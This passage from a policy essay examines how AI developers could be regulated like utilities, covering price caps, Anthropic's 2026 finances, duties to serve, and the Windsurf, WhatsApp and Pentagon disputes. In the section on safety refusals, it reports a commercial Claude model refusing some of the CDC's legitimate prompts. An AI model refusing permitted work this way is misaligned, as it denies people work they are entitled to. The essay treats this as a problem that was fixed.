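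Computing contracts raise a similar question. Anthropic usually orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026), which compares the company to an airline that must pay for its planes whether or not the seats are full. In the third quarter, Anthropic also spent $5 billion on short-term computing at much higher prices. A regulator could call this spending imprudent because the company should have ordered more in advance, but could also have called unused capacity imprudent if Anthropic had ordered more and demand had disappointed.

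Some costs also cover several products. One training run may support a chatbot, a coding tool and the company's own research, and no formula can determine how much of its cost belongs to each. The problem is worse for Google, which runs its models on its own chips in data centres that also serve its search engine. If only one product has a capped price, a company gains by assigning as much of the shared cost to it as the regulator will accept.

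### The incentive to build too much

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out a flaw in cost-of-service regulation. The regulator passes operating costs through to customers without a mark-up, but pays a return on capital. If s is the allowed return, r is the return investors actually require and K is the rate base, then the company's profit above what investors require is

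(s − r) × K

If s is higher than r, the company can raise this profit only by investing more.

Suppose Osprey needs to serve more customers. It can buy $4 billion of chips that last four years, or pay engineers $1 billion a year to make its existing models run more efficiently. If investors require a return of 8 per cent, the chips cost $1.32 billion in the first year ($1 billion of depreciation plus a $320 million return), so the engineers are cheaper. But if the regulator allows a return of 10 per cent, shareholders earn $80 million more than they require on the chips and nothing extra on the engineers, so Osprey buys the chips.

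Critics with different politics make this complaint about power companies. American Affairs calls the system "spend more, make more". Knowledge Problem says the system helped electrify the country in the twentieth century but now leads utilities to build wires when software could get more out of the existing ones. *Gridlocked* (2026), from the progressive group Groundwork Collaborative, argues that the current model rewards inefficient building, and reports that utilities asked for a record $31 billion in rate increases in 2025.

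An AI company might be able to enlarge its rate base without building anything. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service, which counts as an operating expense. Strauss and O'Reilly report that it now increasingly leases the equipment, including $161 billion in five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and that its accounts treat these leases more like investments. If a regulator followed the same accounting, the leased chips would go into the rate base. A company that paid 6 per cent interest on a $100 billion lease and was allowed a 10 per cent return would earn an extra $4 billion a year on equipment that somebody else had financed.

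Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has dealt with this since 2013 by adding a fixed share of a network company's total spending to the rate base, whether the money goes on cables or staff. An AI regulator that used cost-of-service pricing would need something similar from the start.

Economists argued for decades about how large the Averch-Johnson effect is in practice. Steve Cicala's *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (2015) provides some of the best evidence. It compares what power plants paid for coal after some states ended cost-of-service regulation with what similar plants paid in states that kept it. The deregulated plants cut their coal costs by about 12 per cent relative to the others and bought from more productive mines. They also became less likely to use expensive equipment to meet pollution limits when they could burn cleaner coal instead, as Averch and Johnson would have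 predicted.

The price of gas did not fall in the same way. Gas has a public market price, so a regulator can easily see when a plant has overpaid. Power plants buy much of their coal through private contracts, and its quality varies, so overpayment is harder to spot. Computing contracts look more like coal contracts. Strauss and O'Reilly complained that Anthropic had not disclosed how much it paid each cloud supplier or filed the contracts with its prospectus.

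Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, so paying 12 per cent more for the same things would waste about $1.2 billion. Careless purchasing under a cap could easily cost customers more than they saved from the limit on profit.

### Capping the price by formula

A formula cap avoids most of this by leaving costs out of the annual calculation:

new price = old price × (1 + inflation − X)

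X is the yearly improvement in efficiency that the regulator expects. If the company does better than X, it keeps the difference until the next review, so it has a reason to bargain hard and to hire the efficiency engineers. Britain introduced the method for British Telecom in 1984 with an X of 3 per cent, and raised X to 7.5 per cent by 1993 as the company kept finding savings. The United States adopted a version for AT&T's long-distance prices in 1989.

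A price cap on AI would need a much larger X. If a developer charges $10 per million tokens, inflation is 3 per cent and X is 30 per cent, the new price is 10 × (1 + 0.03 − 0.30) = $7.30.

Now suppose competition halves the market price to $5. The cap is still $7.30, so it no longer holds prices down and might even raise them. *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (Christopher Knittel and Victor Stango, 2003) found evidence that state limits on American credit card interest rates gave banks a number to settle on, so that some charged the maximum when competition might have produced lower rates. With only a few leading AI developers, a legal maximum of $7.30 could become the usual price.

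A higher X would constrain prices, but an error in setting it compounds quickly. After three years of 3 per cent inflation, an X of 30 per cent cuts the $10 price to $3.89, while an X of 60 per cent cuts it to 80 cents. If the true cost is $2, the lower X leaves a large profit and the higher one bankrupts the company. British Telecom's regulator could correct an error of two or three percentage points at the next review.

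### What the cap should measure

The price per token is also a poor thing to cap, because the number of tokens a task takes can change. Suppose a cap cuts a company's price by 27 per cent, from $10 to $7.30 per million tokens, and its new model writes out longer reasoning and uses twice as many tokens for the same task. A job that took a million tokens and cost $10 now takes two million and costs $14.60, even though the company has obeyed the cap. To hold the cost of the job to $7.30, the regulator would have to cap the price at $3.65 per million tokens.

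Companies also divide text into tokens in different ways, and a developer could change its method so that the same page counts as more tokens. Strauss and O'Reilly want a common definition of a token so that investors can compare companies, and a price regulator would need one even more.

The regulator could cap the price of a task instead. It might choose a few hundred standard jobs, such as fixing a software bug or summarising a contract, run them every month and limit the average bill. But the cap would need to be adjusted for quality. If the old model cost $10 per attempt and succeeded half the time, each success cost $20. If the new one costs $14.60 per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten, each success costs about $16.20. Customers are better off, even though the change would count as a 46 per cent price increase under a simple cap per task.

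The test tasks would have to change often, because a developer could train its model to be brief on them. In choosing the tasks, a regulator would also be deciding which uses of AI matter. A basket of software bugs to fix would be a poor measure of the cost of a chatbot that helps with homework.

Quality can rise or fall under a price cap. Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka (2010), in *Incentive Regulation, Service Quality, and Standards in U.S. Electricity Distribution*, studied 78 American power companies between 1993 and 1999. Power cuts lasted significantly longer under incentive regulation, which includes formula caps, but did not clearly become more frequent. This would make sense if the companies were saving money on repair crews. The increase in duration disappeared where regulators had also set standards for service quality.

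An AI company under a price cap could save money by sending difficult questions to a smaller model, cutting short the model's reasoning or making customers wait, and many customers would not notice for months. It might also spend less on safety. A formula cap should therefore come with minimum standards for accuracy and speed, which the regulator should check through ordinary customer accounts that the company cannot recognise as the regulator's.

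New models are the hardest to cap because the formula needs an old price. A developer could withdraw a model with a capped price and launch a slightly different one at any price. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, dealt with this problem in broadband in 2018 by capping the wholesale price of one basic fast connection and leaving faster ones mostly uncapped. Customers could always fall back on the basic connection, which limited what the network owner could charge for anything better. An AI regulator could likewise cap the price of last year's model and leave this year's uncapped, provided the company had to keep last year's available.

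### What is happening to token prices

A cap on the price of last year's model might have little effect at the moment. In 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4, then its best model. Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, according to the investor research in Sacra's *Anthropic*, so customers pay 73 per cent less for a much better model. That is a larger cut than an X of 30 per cent would have required.

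The best models have not become cheaper at the same rate. Sacra lists Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, only a third less than Opus 4 cost. By contrast, the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given test score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. Customers who don't need the latest abilities therefore pay much less than those who do.

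Customers' bills may also grow because they use more tokens. Sacra describes an Anthropic research project in which about 950 AI agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours. At Opus 5.5's list prices, before discounts, that many tokens would cost a customer between $840 and $4,200, depending on the mix of input and output. A customer with such a bill may well feel overcharged, but a cap on the price per token would not limit how many tokens they use.

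Competition explains at least some of the price cuts. OpenAI has been cutting its prices aggressively, according to Sacra, and Chinese developers offer open-weight models that other companies can host. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions and contract discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

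### Is there any excess profit to cap?

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing show revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. The company attributed the loss mainly to short-term computing and $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

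| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | about $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating profit | $2.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Adjusted profit as a share of revenue | 19 per cent | 15 per cent |

The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion is of almost no use to a price regulator, because most of it comes from the rising value of notes that will convert into Anthropic shares, not from serving customers.

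The adjusted figures, which also appear in Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), leave out Anthropic's donations and the shares it gives its staff. Utility commissions often refuse to let companies charge customers for charitable gifts, so a regulator might well leave out the donations too. The shares are a real cost of employing people, and by subtraction they came to roughly $1.1 billion in the quarter. If a regulator counted them, Anthropic's profit would have been about $1.4 billion, or 8 per cent of revenue.

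This leaves little profit for a general cap to remove. Even if the regulator removed all the adjusted profit and sales stayed the same, prices would fall by less than 15 per cent, and only once. The ordinary price cuts on Opus were several times larger.

By contrast, Anthropic's margin on serving customers is about 85 per cent. According to Kahn, the company spent $2.4 billion in the first half of the year on serving the tokens that brought in most of its $16.28 billion revenue. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* has the same figure in its title. Anyone who argues that AI companies overcharge will start from this number.

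Most of the rest was spent on making models. Kahn gives a figure of $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, but that exceeds the $8.945 billion total that EconoTimes reports, so it must include more than computing. If $2.4 billion of the total was spent on serving customers, about $6.5 billion was left for research and other uses. A regulator who set prices at the cost of serving customers would make the same mistake as one who limited the power company to its 3 cents of fuel.

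Whether there is excess profit therefore depends on how the regulator treats research. Anthropic counts most of it as a cost in the year it spends the money. Suppose a developer's research spending doubles every year, from $1 billion three years ago to $8 billion this year. If the regulator counts all research spending in the year it occurs, this year's cost is $8 billion. If it spreads each year's spending equally over four years, this year's cost is (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) ÷ 4 = $3.75 billion, and the company's profit is $4.25 billion higher. So a fast-growing developer can report a loss and still charge far more than its current models cost to make.

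A hostile regulator could argue that Anthropic's profits are too high. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it has spent only about $10 billion of its investors' money. A commission would normally exclude most of the unspent cash from the rate base, because the company isn't using it to serve customers. A 10 per cent return on $10 billion would be $1 billion a year, and Anthropic made more than that in one quarter, even after deducting the cost of paying staff in shares.

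Anthropic would reply that its early investors could have lost everything, and that a 10 per cent return suits owners of power lines, who take much less risk. The company also has $895 billion in future commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, which would be hard to meet on a utility's profit. Both points are reasonable, and on this evidence the case for a general cap is weak. It would become stronger if Anthropic's growth slowed and its margins stayed the same, because much of what the company now spends on research would then become profit.

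Company-wide totals can also hide one overpriced product. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic does not report how many tokens it sells or what it earns and spends on each, whereas American oil and gas producers have to report their output, average price and average production cost. If AI companies reported the same figures for each major product, a regulator could at least do the division that gave Osprey's $4.40, which Anthropic's accounts do not currently allow.

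### How low a cap can go

Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas (1944) is the leading American case on when a low rate becomes confiscation. The commission had ordered a gas company to cut its charges by about $3.6 million a year. It allowed a return of 6.5 per cent on a rate base of about $34 million. The company wanted 8 per cent on $66 million, its estimate of what the property was worth.

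The Supreme Court sided with the commission, and it stopped requiring any particular method and looked at the overall result. A rate should let the company keep its finances sound, attract capital and pay investors about what they could earn from businesses of similar risk. That last condition would help an AI company, because businesses as risky as Anthropic usually promise investors much more than 6.5 per cent.

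Duquesne Light v. Barasch (1989) bears directly on failed training runs. Pennsylvania utilities had cancelled four of several planned nuclear plants. State regulators accepted that the spending had been prudent, but a state law barred utilities from charging customers for plants that never served anyone. The Supreme Court upheld the law, so Duquesne could not recover from its customers the roughly $35 million it had spent on the cancelled plants.

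A legislature could therefore make AI investors pay for failed runs, within limits. Duquesne's loss was under 2 per cent of its rate base and did not threaten its finances. Osprey's $6 billion loss is 15 per cent of its rate base, and a court might rule differently unless successful runs earned a higher return to compensate. The Court also warned that a state would raise serious constitutional questions if it switched back and forth between methods so that investors bore the losses on bad investments but missed the gains on good ones. An AI regulator should decide who pays for failed runs before anyone knows which runs have failed.

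The Constitution does not guarantee a profit. In Market Street Railway v. Railroad Commission (1945), the Supreme Court upheld a fare cut for a San Francisco streetcar company that was already failing as it lost passengers. A developer losing money because its rivals have better models could not attribute those losses to the cap. Anthropic would have a stronger case because it could show that a 15 per cent price cut would eliminate its adjusted profit while it still had computing bills to pay.

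Litigation takes years, and a model may be obsolete within a year. Utility regulators often let a company charge a disputed price during the case, on the condition that it refunds customers if it loses. The same arrangement would suit AI, because a developer that won after three years could not go back and sell an old model at a higher price.

### Lighter rules

Several rules would deal with particular complaints about prices without requiring a regulator to work out what a token should cost.

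**Published tariffs.** Developers already publish list prices, so a duty to publish would mostly affect their private contracts with large customers. Kahn reports that Anthropic offers discounted token prices to companies that commit to a minimum spend over several years. Publishing those discounts would help other customers bargain, but would also help competitors watch each other. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices buyers actually paid for ready-mixed concrete. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard (1997) found that prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, probably because each supplier could see and match its rivals' discounts. With so few frontier developers, it would be safer for them to publish list prices and the cost of standard tasks, and to file their private contracts confidentially with the regulator.

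**A ban on personalised prices.** An AI company can learn a lot about what a customer would pay, because it may see the customer's software, its deadlines and how often it tries a competitor's model. Kestrel could use this information to charge a hospital $12 per million tokens and a start-up $6 for the same service. A law could forbid prices based on data about an individual customer while allowing discounts that anyone in a published category can claim, such as students or companies that buy in bulk. Some personalised prices are discounts for people who could not otherwise afford the product. The ban would end some of these, but the published categories would preserve most of them.

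**A low-cost basic tier.** Frazier (2026) worries in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* that justice and opportunity will go to people with large AI budgets. Landlords, for example, already hire lawyers when their tenants cannot, and unequal access to AI could widen that gap. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone will not close the divide. One precedent for a low-cost tier is Lifeline, a federal programme that takes up to $9.25 a month off poor households' phone or internet bills.

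If 20 million people each paid $4 a month less than a basic AI service cost to provide, the shortfall would be $960 million a year. A levy of about 1 per cent on $100 billion of industry revenue would cover it. Deciding what the basic tier includes is harder. People can already use chatbots for free, so a company could satisfy a vague rule by offering what it gives away now. Poorer users lack the capacity to run agents on long jobs, which is also the most expensive service to provide. The law could require the basic tier to complete a set number of standard tasks each month, and raise the number as costs fall.

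**Caps triggered by market power.** Regulators can limit price caps to companies with market power, as they do for American railways. Since 1980 the federal regulator has been able to judge whether a freight rate is reasonable only if the railway faces no effective competition for that traffic and charges more than 180 per cent of its variable cost. The threshold for AI would have to be higher. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times the cost of serving tokens, so almost any developer that pays for its own research would exceed 180 per cent.

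An AI statute could instead require evidence about a particular service before the regulator could cap its price. The regulator might have to find that, for a full year, no rival or open-weight model had come close to matching the service and its price had stayed well above full cost, including research. The cap would lapse after two years unless the regulator showed both things again.

Capping only renewal prices would protect the hospitals that depend on Tally, and there is a precedent in insurance. Since January 2022, British home and motor insurers have been barred from charging renewing customers more than new customers for the same policy. Under the same rule, Tally could not charge its existing hospitals more than it charges new ones. Tally might respond by raising its price for new hospitals, but then it would lose them to its competitors.

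## Setting duties to serve and to keep serving

A cap on Tally's renewal prices would not help the hospitals that depend on it if Tally left the market in response. Regulators who control prices therefore usually impose service duties too. Sitaraman lists continuity, reliability, equal treatment of similar users and universal access among the historical goals of utility law, and a legislature can write a separate duty for each. The hospitals that use Tally need most of these duties. Kestrel's customers need few of them because they can switch easily.

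### Serving everyone who asks

Under the Communications Act, a telephone carrier must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request, at a just and reasonable charge. For AI, the duty might read:

> An operator that offers a covered service to the public must supply it to anyone in the United States who accepts the published terms and pays a reasonable published price. It may refuse only for non-payment, fraud, a capacity shortage handled under a rationing plan filed in advance, or a danger that meets the safety test.

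The draft mentions price because a company can refuse customers by charging a fee they cannot afford. In October 2025 Meta announced a ban on rival general-purpose AI assistants in WhatsApp's business software, which had let users message ChatGPT or Perplexity. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026 and left only Meta's own assistant on WhatsApp. In March, with an EU antitrust investigation under way, Meta readmitted its rivals for a fee. In May it offered them one free month, as Hancock reports in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

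On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. It had provisionally found that the fee was equivalent to the ban, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). Disobeying the order could cost Meta up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties.

The full decision rejected Meta's arguments that its rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored real access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The first argument is probably Meta's best, since people can easily use ChatGPT without WhatsApp. The law firm Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* treats as open whether access is indispensable or merely attractive. In 2025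 the EU's highest court held, in a case about Google's Android Auto, that access need not be indispensable if the owner built the platform for other companies to use. An American statute should say whether a duty to serve applies only when access is indispensable.

The order came almost five months after the ban took effect, even though the Commission was using an emergency power, last used in 2019. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026), the EU's competition chief, said that acting only after the investigation ended might have been too late. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules set in advance for much the same reason, and because each antitrust case settles only one dispute.

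A regulator could measure compliance by the share of valid requests for service that the operator connects within five days, and could submit test requests under other names. An operator may be unable to serve everyone when computing power runs short. When American gas pipelines ran short in the 1970s, they rationed supply under plans that put homes and hospitals ahead of factories that could burn other fuels. An AI operator should file a similar plan before a shortage and apply it to its own products as well. Otherwise it could refuse anyone it disliked by claiming that it had no spare chips.

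### Treating similar customers alike

The Communications Act also forbids "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between customers for like service. The Windsurf dispute shows what this might mean for AI. In June 2025 Anthropic gave the coding company less than a week's notice that it would withdraw nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Windsurf had been willing to keep paying, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf offered a discount on Google's Gemini and removed direct access for free users, who could still reach Claude by connecting their own Anthropic accounts.

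Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, and that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned limited computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). The American Bazaar noted at the time that rival coding tools such as Cursor and Devin had direct access to Claude 4 while Windsurf did not, a difference that a shortage alone does not explain. OpenAI's deal later collapsed, and Cognition announced that it was buying Windsurf. Two days after that announcement, on 16 July, Windsurf's paying users got Claude Sonnet 4.

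A rule against this kind of treatment might read:

> An operator must offer the same models, release dates, capacity and notice to customers who buy similar volumes, pose similar risks and cost a similar amount to serve, whether or not a competitor owns them.

Anthropic could reasonably object to the last sentence, because a rival that buys access to a model can study it closely and train its own models on the answers. Operators should therefore be able to forbid such training by contract and cut off customers who break the contract. Even then, forcing a company to supply its competitors indefinitely is a strong measure, and it makes most sense where customers have no alternative supplier. Windsurf had other models to offer, so 60 days' notice would have prevented most of the harm.

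The regulator could check compliance by comparing prices, launch dates, error rates and waiting times across customers, including the operator's own applications. Operators could evade the rule by defining customer categories so narrowly that each contains one customer, such as coding companies that buy between 9 and 10 trillion tokens a month. The regulator should therefore approve the categories. If favouritism continues, the remaining remedy is to separate the businesses.

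### Regional bans and restricted models

Utilities owe service only within a territory, and the draft access duty applies only within the United States. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking requests to its programming interface from China and other places where it does not offer the service. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies anywhere in the world from using its services if they are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could lose access while a local competitor kept it. Anthropic explained that such owners may have to share data or cooperate with their governments' intelligence services.

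Companies can also threaten to leave a region as a bargaining tactic. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI law, then withdrew the remark within days. A power company can't credibly make that threat, because it needs approval to leave.

Restricting a dangerous model is easier to defend. By limiting Mythos to selected partners, Anthropic kept a tool for finding and exploiting software flaws away from criminals. But software makers outside the programme could not use it to check their own code. A duty to serve could require the developer to publish its entry criteria, decide on each application within 20 working days and widen access as software companies fixed the flaws, but it would not require an open release.

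### The Pentagon dispute

The US government has tried to dictate the terms on which an AI company serves it. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

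On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. But Hegseth also gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The Defense Department could not do without Anthropic at once, even though Hegseth had called the company a security risk.

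The courts have disagreed about this. In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington rejected the retaliation claim and upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases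 since 2018.

Neither court had to decide whether the government can force a developer to serve it, because Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act. But the rulings do help a drafter separate restrictions on use from continuity of service. The appeals court worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, which is a problem of continuity. Lin found that Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual, and that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. A statute could therefore let a supplier rule out certain uses before signing a contract, and forbid it to interrupt the agreed service afterwards.

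This might satisfy some of the Pentagon's supporters. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, disagrees with Lin but accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". He objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

### A test for safety refusals

A duty to serve needs an exception for danger, and a company that wants to exclude a rival will try to use it. The exception could read:

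> An operator may refuse, limit or end service for safety if it meets five conditions. (a) A policy it published beforehand must name the serious harm to others that the customer or use could cause. (b) The operator must have evidence of that danger from tests, incidents or the customer's conduct. (c) It must apply the same rule to everyone who poses the same risk, including its own divisions. (d) No lesser measure, such as monitoring or a restricted version, would be enough. (e) The operator must give written reasons within five days, and the customer may appeal to the regulator, which must decide within 30 days. An operator may never refuse service because a customer competes with it or criticises it.

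Existing customers should keep their service during an appeal unless the danger is immediate. The operator should have to prove its case because it knows the model best, but it could show sensitive test results to the regulator in private.

Condition (c) will probably expose most pretexts, because a company that truly thinks a use is too dangerous will also give up the money it could make from that use. Condition (d) deals with honest mistakes. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to Lin's order, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A public-health agency can prove who it is, so the company had no need to treat it like an anonymous user asking about viruses.

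| Refusal | Danger claimed | Same rule for everyone? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | None | No, rival coding tools kept access | Fails |
| Chinese-owned companies | Help to a hostile government | Yes | Passes for the best models, but not for those that open-weight models already match |
| Mythos | Attacks on software | Unclear without published criteria | Passes if the criteria are fair |
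| Chatbots on WhatsApp | None to the public, only technical strain | No, Meta's own assistant stayed | Fails |
| Claude in autonomous weapons | Deadly mistakes | Apparently | Passes if tests support it |
| Claude in mass surveillance | Loss of privacy through lawful searches | Apparently | Depends on the statute |

Surveillance is the hardest case. Anthropic's technical reason was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. It also thought that existing law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. Congress could reply that elected officials should decide which searches are lawful, and that a power company does not ask what the police do with their electricity. But a developer, unlike a power company, may have special knowledge of how its product fails in this kind of work. A reasonable compromise is to accept refusals based on evidence about the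 model, and to leave objections of principle to ordinary contract negotiation unless the government has no other supplier.

By analogy with railway law, an AI company's refusal to serve a particular use deserves less weight once a public body has set safety standards for that use. American railways have tried to refuse chlorine and radioactive cargo because an accident could bankrupt them. In 2009 the federal rail regulator told Union Pacific that it had to quote rates for carrying chlorine from Utah to Texas and Louisiana. Other agencies had already written detailed safety rules for such cargo, so the railway could not substitute its own.

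### Setting a quality standard

Power companies report how many minutes the average customer goes without electricity each year. They multiply the length of each outage by the number of customers affected, add up the results and divide by the total number of customers. A five-hour failure that hits a fifth of customers adds one hour to the average. The average American customer lost power for about 11 hours in 2024, mostly because of hurricanes. Excluding major storms, the figure is usually about two hours a year.

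AI companies usually quote uptime, the percentage of time a service works. OpenAI has offered a 99.9 per cent guarantee to customers who buy reserved capacity, which allows 8.8 hours of failure a year. At 99.5 per cent the allowance is 44 hours. In June 2025 a single disruption to ChatGPT lasted more than ten hours, long enough to use up a year's allowance at 99.9 per cent if it had affected everyone. A standard for AI might read:

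> Each month, at least 99.9 per cent of valid requests must get a complete answer within the published time limit. The operator must credit customers automatically for any shortfall.

Counting failed requests is better than counting hours of downtime, because a failure at noon on a Monday does more harm than one at night. The count should include failures caused by the operator's suppliers. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, the AI search service Perplexity went down too. Perplexity could not repair Amazon's systems, but an operator can pay for spare capacity on another cloud. A standard that excused suppliers' failures would give it no reason to do so.

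The standard's main weakness is that it measures whether an answer arrives but does not measure its quality, so it needs the same accuracy checks as a price cap. An average can also hide a few customers with terrible service, which is why Britain makes power networks pay individual households after long outages. For AI, the regulator could publish the figure for the worst-served 5 per cent of customers alongside the average.

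### Reaching people the market leaves out

Universal service used to mean running wires to remote farms. Chatbots use existing networks, so different people are left out. Some cannot afford agents that work for hours, and others speak languages that the models handle poorly or that are more expensive to use. In 2023 Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another, so at the same price per token, two people could pay very different amounts for the same text.

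> Operators must offer the basic tier to every eligible person, in each language spoken at home by at least 500,000 residents, at the published quality standard. The regulator must pay the net cost from a fund. The levy for that fund may not exceed 2 per cent of AI revenue without a new law.

The telephone industry shows why the draft needs a ceiling. American carriers pay a percentage of their interstate and international revenue into the Universal Service Fund. In 2000 the rate was below 6 per cent. For the third quarter of 2026 it was 38.8 per cent, according to the FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *USF Contribution Factor Hits Record 38.8% in Third Quarter* (2026) calls this the highest rate in the fund's history. Carriers may pass the charge on to customers, so a customer with $20 of interstate charges can pay another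 $7.76.

The rate rose even though the fund needed less money, because the fund's cost fell by 7 per cent while the revenue base fell by almost 9 per cent. The regulator sets the rate by dividing the fund's quarterly cost by an adjusted revenue base. TLP's *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q3 Contribution Factor* (2026) puts that base at $5.17 billion, so a rate of 38.8 per cent raises about $2.0 billion. Three quarters earlier the base was $5.66 billion, according to TLP's *FCC Announces 2025 Q4 USC Contribution Factor* (2025), and a rate of 38.1 per cent raised about $2.16 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected at 37.6% in 2026* (2025) explains that the fund now mainly supports broadband but still charges voice revenue, so the shrinking voice business is paying for the growing broadband business.

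The spending subject to an AI levy could shrink in the same way. If half of it moved to open-weight models that companies ran on their own computers, the rate would have to double to raise the same amount, giving the remaining customers another reason to leave. A levy on computing power would be harder to escape, because every model needs chips, but it would also fall on other users of computing power, such as weather forecasters and film studios.

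Congress could instead pay from general taxes, which would spread the cost most widely, but a later Congress could stop paying. About 23 million households were receiving help with their internet bills from the Affordable Connectivity Program when its money ran out in 2024. A levy does not need renewing each year, and the Supreme Court upheld the telephone fund in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), as JSI's *FCC Sets Fourth Quarter 2025 USF Contribution Factor at 38.1%* (2025) notes. The Court reasoned that Congress had given the regulator enough guidance about what to fund and how much to raise. An AI statute should give similar guidance by defining who is eligible and what the basic tier includes.

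The regulator should measure success by how many eligible people complete tasks they could not complete before. Counting enrolments would be misleading, because many enrolled people might already have been using free chatbots.

### Retiring a model

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner or built routines around it. After loud complaints, OpenAI restored it to paying customers within days. On 29 January 2026 the company gave 15 days' notice that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which amounts to several hundred thousand people given ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

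Under the Communications Act, a telephone carrier needs a certificate from the FCC before it stops serving a community, and the FCC considers whether customers have a reasonable substitute. Many applications have been granted automatically after 31 days for carriers without market power, or 60 days for dominant ones, unless the FCC stepped in. Under the stricter Natural Gas Act, a pipeline company may not abandon a service until the federal energy regulator has found, after a hearing, that the gas is running out or that the public interest permits the abandonment.

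The duty to keep serving can even outlast the contract under which the service began. In California v. Southland Royalty (1978), landowners in Texas had leased their gas rights for 50 years to a company that sold the gas across state lines. When the lease ended, they wanted to sell the gas inside Texas, where prices were higher. The Supreme Court held that the gas had to keep flowing to the interstate market until the regulator approved a change. Such a rule discourages anyone from starting a service they might want to end.

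Gas regulators later dealt with this by approving some abandonments in advance, which the Supreme Court accepted in 1991. AI law could start there:

When an operator launches a covered model, it must publish the earliest date on which it may retire the model. It must also give dependent customers enough notice for nine in ten of them to replace it. To retire the model sooner, the operator needs the regulator's approval, which is granted automatically unless the regulator objects within 30 days. Replacing the model with a substantially different one under the same name counts as retirement.

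A ChatGPT user might get 60 days' notice, the minimum Anthropic already promises business customers before it retires a public model. Tally's hospitals would get about 18 months. The regulator could check compliance by surveying customers after each retirement and counting how many had to stop work because they hadn't yet found a replacement.

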